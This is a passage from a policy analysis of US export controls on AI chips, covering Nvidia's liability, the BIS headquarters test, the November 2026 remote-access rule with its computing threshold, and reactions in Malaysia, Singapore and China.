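Under current law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a distributor's customers do with its chips unless it had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Teter defended this position by comparing chips with Toyota pickup trucks, some of which ended up with the militant group ISIS. He told the committees that Nvidia's products have no "inherent tracking mechanism" and that Dell could not say where all its laptops are either.

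The comparison is fair for a single graphics card but less convincing for AI servers, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and must run in a data center. Huang himself has argued that such servers are easy to track, and Nvidia's monitoring software now makes tracking them easier.

Bessent prefers to compare Nvidia with a bank. He said that if a bank had complied as poorly as Nvidia, federal examiners would already be inside and many executives would have lost their jobs. Banks have to know their customers and can face penalties for failing to check. But a bank holds the customer's account and sees each payment, while a chip maker may never hear from a buyer after the sale. The comparison fits cloud companies better because they deal with their customers every day.

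Critics who want manufacturers to bear more responsibility have a strong argument, since Nvidia gets paid for a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to China. If Nvidia were liable for diversion, it would have a reason to pay for inspections, choose distributors carefully and make them name their customers. Opponents can reply that Nvidia might instead stop selling to small resellers or whole countries, cutting off honest buyers.

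Liability would also have to be heavy to have much effect. Suppose a manufacturer sells $100 million of chips that are certain to reach China, and investigators detect a quarter of such cases, as in Epoch AI's central estimate. The largest civil fine is usually twice the value of the sale, or $200 million, so the expected fine is at most $50 million. A manufacturer that earned more than this on the order would still profit on average. This calculation leaves out criminal charges, damage to the manufacturer's reputation and the loss of export privileges, which could cost it far more.

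A narrower rule could require Nvidia to tell BIS whenever a customer refuses an inspection or goes on the no-sell list, and to warn the server makers that buy its chips. Nvidia would have to share only what it already knows, without tracing every resale. Such a warning might have kept Megaspeed from importing Nvidia hardware months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

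## Overseas subsidiaries, rented computing and chips already installed

A Chinese company can use advanced US chips without bringing them to China. It can buy them through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia, or rent computing power there from someone else's data center. Buying through a subsidiary has required a license since November 2023, although for about a year sellers had reason to doubt that it did. Renting stayed largely unrestricted until November 2026. Data centers outside China therefore hold stocks of mixed legality too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to decide what to do about chips already running there.

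### The headquarters test of November 2023

The first general rule on AI chips, in October 2022, restricted exports mainly by destination. A Chinese cloud company needed a license to bring H100s to Shanghai, but its branch in Singapore could generally order them without one, and engineers in Shanghai could then use them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded a year later with a headquarters test. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license if it knew that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, was headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

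The test depends much more on who owns the buyer than on who uses the chips. Suppose that in 2024 a Chinese company wanted to use 2,000 H100s in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The seller needed a license if the company's own subsidiary bought them, but generally not if a Malaysian company bought them and rented them all to the Chinese company, even though the same engineers in Beijing would have done the same work on the same machines.

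### A year of doubt

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful AI chips. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious users while making chips available to buyers and countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule.

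Because a worldwide requirement also covers Chinese subsidiaries, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the top tier of chips, 3A090.a, into the new worldwide provision. It left the test for the weaker tier, 3A090.b, where it was.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The government had thus told exporters to disregard the provision that contained the headquarters test for the strongest chips. Read literally, the announcement meant that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license for a mid-range chip but not for a B200. The table shows how far this uncertainty extended.

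| Sale between May 2025 and May 2026 | Did it need a license? |
|---|---|
| H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai | Yes |
| H200s to its subsidiary in Vietnam | Yes, because the country already required one |
| Chips in the weaker tier to its subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, under the original headquarters test |
| H200s to its subsidiary in Malaysia | In doubt |

The doubt applied to only one kind of sale, but it was the most valuable kind for a Chinese company that wanted to train large models abroad.

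### The guidance of May 31, 2026

BIS settled the question with a page of guidance. The requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to those buyers, only sales to others.

This is accurate as regulatory history, but it is hard on sellers. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* points out that the provision now containing the test imposes strict liability. BIS can therefore penalize a dealer who checked the buyer's ownership and made an honest mistake, or whose lawyers advised that no license was necessary. The guidance refers readers to the procedure for voluntary disclosure.

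BIS was more lenient with companies that already had chips. "Bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise follow the regulations do not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice from BIS." Without this sentence, the guidance could have put such operators in breach immediately, because they would have learned from it that their chips might have needed a license, and General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use a chip once they know of a violation.

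#### What the guidance leaves open

Hogan Lovells reads the sentence as "suggesting" that continued use would not violate General Prohibition Ten. This cautious wording is justified because BIS neither licensed the chips nor declared the original sales lawful. BIS also left several practical questions unanswered.

BIS did not define "bona fide". A subsidiary that ordered chips under its Chinese parent's name in 2025 has a good claim to the description, unlike one that hid the parent behind a local holding company. Many buyers probably fall between these two cases.

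The sentence also covers fewer activities than the prohibition does. General Prohibition Ten extends to selling, financing and transporting a chip, none of which the guidance mentions. A subsidiary in Johor can keep running its H200s, but a bank that refinances them or an investor that buys the data center has no such assurance. It is also unclear what happens if an operator learns from another source, such as a letter from its supplier, that a particular server was unlicensed. Arguably, it would then have to stop using the server because of the letter, not "because of this guidance".

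A good argument for leniency is that BIS let the doubt last for a year, and shutting down working data centers in friendly countries would have punished operators for the agency's delay. But leniency also rewards the buyers who moved fastest. A Chinese company that bought chips through a subsidiary during that year may keep the computing power, while a competitor that waited for an answer has to apply for a license.

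### The rule of November 19, 2026

Eighteen months after announcing that it would abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, the administration formally repealed it and put new controls in its place. Johnson reports that BIS used its power to act without prior notice and comment. The new rule is already in force, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, an unusual admission for an agency. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has complained about Commerce's control of the Entity List, therefore had a direct say in this rule.

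Outside the countries that already required a license, a seller of AI chips now has to check who owns the buyer, whom the data center serves and which country it is in. The seller needs a license if any column of the table has a yes.

| Buyer and data center | Chinese parent? | More than 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers? | One of the five listed countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan, for a small research project | Yes | No | No |
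| Japanese cloud company in Osaka that rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company | No | Yes | No |
| Malaysian cloud company in Johor with only Malaysian customers | No | No | Yes |
| US cloud company in Johor with only Malaysian customers | No | No | Exempt if the seller files reports |
| US cloud company in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company | No | Yes | Exempt if the seller files reports |

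The last two rows show that a US headquarters removes the country requirement but apparently not the customer requirement. A data center in the United States seems to fall outside all three, because delivering a chip from Texas to Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company could still rent computing there, although US investigators could easily reach the provider.

#### How much computing power is "significant"

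The new data center requirement applies when companies with Chinese headquarters or parents get access to a "significant" volume of computing power, which BIS sets at more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). For the H100, with its TPP of 15,832, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 H100s

Stronger chips reach it sooner.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
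|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,404 | 301 |
| H100, H800 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 758 | 95 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 | 72 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 42 |

The training run DeepSeek reported for its V3 model would take about five months on 758 H100s, instead of 57 days on the larger cluster the company named. The threshold therefore slows a developer that trains at a single site but doesn't make training impossible. V3 dates from the end of 2024, however, and many newer models need more computing power.

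BIS says that "an entity" may not receive more than this threshold without a license, while Morrison Foerster describes it as a total for "companies". The difference matters to an operator with two Chinese customers who rent 500 H100s each. Each customer is below the threshold, but together they are well above it, so a cautious operator would add their rentals together.

#### Linked data centers

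BIS counts data centers together when their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among them. Five sites linked this way that each give a Chinese customer 600 H100s count as one site with 3,000.

The customer could rent more chips if the sites belong to unrelated companies. For example, it could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and have 7,000 in total, with no provider above the threshold. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the connections between distant sites are slow, but it would work much better for inference, since each site can answer users on its own. BIS wants to limit both, but this part of the rule is likely to limit training more.

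#### Who needs the license, and when

At the time of sale, the duty falls on the seller if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a data center. BIS expects sellers, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the controls, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US parts is not available.

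A data center may also cross the threshold later. Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original export. The requirement would therefore cover a cloud company that bought used H100s from another operator.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. Large rentals to Chinese companies are therefore still possible, but BIS can now refuse them or attach conditions.

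#### The exemption for recommender systems

The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS considers these systems less threatening to national security. The exemption spares companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok, from needing a license for every large data center that serves their foreign users.

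The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can also train a language model. Suppose ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand to recommend videos. If it switches 1,000 of them to training a chatbot at night, it exceeds the threshold for those hours. The operator would see the chips running either way. It could ask the customer to certify what it runs, but that relies on the customer's honesty. It could also look for differences in power use and network traffic, but the traffic evidence might be ambiguous because companies also train their recommender systems.

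### How an operator with mixed customers could comply

A Japanese cloud company with 4,000 H100s in one data center might rent 600 to a Chinese company and the rest to Japanese ones. The Chinese customer would have access to about 9.5 million TPP (600 × 15,832), so no license would be necessary. Renting 200 more would raise its total to about 12.7 million, and the cloud company would need a license before agreeing.

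The effects would extend beyond those 800 chips, because the license requirement covers chips that will be used in a data center above the threshold, no matter who uses each chip. The next shipment to this building would need a license even if all of it were for a Japanese hospital.

The operator could limit its Chinese customers to 750 H100s and enforce the limit in software. It could also apply for a license, or move the Chinese customers to a separate site with no links to the first, so that only shipments to that site would need a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider such a separation. It would leave them less able to shift idle chips to whichever customer wants them, which is how cloud companies make money.

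To enforce a limit, the operator would also need to record how many chips each customer could use at once. A bill for 540,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month could mean that the customer used 750 chips all the time, which is below the threshold, or 1,500 chips half of the time, which is far above it. The operator would also have to know who its customers are, because BIS counts indirect access. A Singaporean reseller that rents 800 H100s on behalf of a company in Shenzhen looks like a Singaporean customer unless the operator asks who will use the chips.

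### Chips installed before the rule

#### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 could cite a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license.

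In the new rule, BIS takes a less lenient view of some earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". The older headquarters test leaves room for dispute because BIS's May guidance applied it to chips "for" entities with Chinese headquarters. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s to fill an order from a single Chinese tenant, an official could argue that the chips were for the tenant. The company would reply that it owned and controlled the chips and sold only a service that BIS had placed outside the regulations.

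The operators seem to have the better argument about ordinary rentals. BIS calls the data center requirement "new" and an "extension of existing controls", which would be odd if the old rules had already covered the same transactions. BIS has a stronger case where the buyer was independent only on paper, for example if the Chinese tenant paid for the chips and chose the staff who ran them. The 2009 opinion was also never a complete defense, because BIS's 2025 guidance had warned cloud companies that some uses of chips they already held, such as training models for Chinese military intelligence, required a license.

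If BIS is right about a past deployment, the seller may have made an unlicensed export. Because liability is strict, good faith would be a weak defense for sales made since January 2025. Anyone who now services or finances the chips would also have to consider whether General Prohibition Ten applies.

#### The 90-day demand

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, any data center that was already above the threshold and wants to continue the service must also obtain a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date "or face future export restrictions." The period ends on February 17, 2027.

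Read literally, "any data center" includes one whose chips all arrived lawfully. But the EAR regulate exports, reexports and transfers. If an operator bought a chip lawfully in 2024 and has rented it to the same Chinese customer ever since, the chip has not moved, and neither its user nor its use has changed. It is therefore unclear which transaction the license would permit.

BIS may have chosen its penalty because of this difficulty. It threatens to restrict future exports but does not say that continuing the service is itself a violation. BIS can restrict exports to an operator without proving that it broke a rule, for instance by adding it to the Entity List. The demand therefore seems to affect lawfully delivered chips in practice, whether or not a court would uphold it. An operator that plans to buy more US chips has a strong reason to comply, while one that plans to run its present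 chips until they wear out has less to lose, though it may still need spare parts.

The demand may also end the tolerance that BIS announced in May for some Chinese subsidiaries. A subsidiary that runs a data center in Johor with 2,000 H200s for its parent in Beijing provides a Chinese company with far more than 12,000,000 TPP. It appears to need a license by February, even if it was a "bona fide" operator in June. A subsidiary with 500 H200s would stay below the threshold and could continue to rely on the May guidance.

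The 90-day period gives operators little time. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator that wants an answer by February 17 would need to apply by about December 17, a month before the comment period closes. Operators must therefore decide whether to apply without knowing if BIS will change the threshold or clarify how to count linked sites. Applying is also risky, because the operator would be disclosing a past deployment whose legality BIS may dispute.

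Morrison Foerster reports that a separate clause covers shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, and gives qualifying ones 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

### Five countries, foreign designers and the repeal

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a license requirement because of the risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system among the possible consequences.

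The exemption for companies with a US headquarters makes the requirement much less disruptive for the largest American cloud companies than for local ones. It also rests on the assumption that ownership is a good guide to risk. That is reasonable, because a US parent is easier to investigate and punish than a shell company in Bangkok, but some of the alleged smugglers in recent cases bought their chips through companies in Texas, Florida and California.

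The rule also affects chip factories, which must presume that an advanced chip belongs in the top tier, 3A090.a, and is meant for data centers, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is based in, or has a parent company in, a country where AI chips need a license. The change targets designs that a Chinese-controlled company sends to a foreign factory through a third country, a method similar to the one Huawei used at TSMC.

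The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule also removes a category that controlled the weights of advanced AI models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so US law still covers chips made in Taiwan. The repeal probably does not settle the status of chips that companies bought while BIS was not enforcing the old rule, because a repeal normally applies only once it takes effect.

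### Reactions in China

Two Chinese ministries responded on November 17. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. This objection is stronger against the new rule than against a ban on shipments to China, because the rule restricts what a Malaysian company may do with its own machines in Malaysia.

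China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", but it also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the dispute arose days before Xi Jinping was to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and that a trade truce between the two countries is due to end in January. Both governments therefore had a reason to leave room for a bargain.

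Renting computing abroad suits Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips at home while they continue to train on the best foreign ones. The rule threatens that arrangement more than a limit on imports would, which may explain why Beijing protested even though it has itself kept most licensed H200s off the mainland.

### Reactions in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government told data centers to comply, asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government did not openly contest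 the rule.

Two weeks later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who buys the chips. Malaysia then asked the US for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Most sales to Malaysia needed no license before November 2026, so BIS had no license files on the buyers, and servers that came from Taiwan may not appear in US export filings either. Nvidia and the server makers probably have the best lists. License applications will now give BIS better information about new chips, but not about those already there.

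Singapore was more concerned about its reputation. A government statement said it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She also said that Singapore was still investigating the cloud company Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). An active investigation is probably Singapore's best argument for gentler treatment, because BIS cited the risk of diversion to justify the country requirement.

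### Reactions in the industry

On November 13, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia were on hold, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. BIS released the final text of the rule three days later, so the text can't have caused the delays. The smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls could do this much damage by themselves.

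Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data center boom. Operators that depend on large Chinese tenants are most at risk. US companies can still bring in chips without a license if their suppliers file reports, and local companies with other customers can apply for a license. Much will depend on how quickly BIS handles applications, because a delay of several months would be expensive for an operator that has already built the hall and is paying for the power connection.

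The industry has until January 19 to ask for changes. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues, and suggests that companies raise their concerns through trade associations as well as directly.

### Congress and enforcement

Members of Congress had wanted to control remote access for some time, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The joint text of the defense bill that negotiators released on December 8 includes three chip-export acts, but not the Remote Access Security Act.

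The November rule achieves part of the same aim without a new law, because BIS attached the requirement to the delivery or transfer of the chips, not to the rental itself. The 90-day demand is therefore the rule's weakest part legally, as existing services involve neither a delivery nor a new transfer. Explicit authority over access would remove this problem and also let BIS control rentals from data centers in the United States, which the rule does not seem to cover.

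Enforcement has hardly begun. The deadline for existing services is more than two months away, and the main criminal cases concern chips that allegedly went to China, not rentals or open sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The first real test will probably be an operator above the threshold that has no license on February 17. BIS would have to decide whether to cut off the operator's supply of chips. A cutoff would also deprive the operator's other customers of that supply, though they may have no connection with China.
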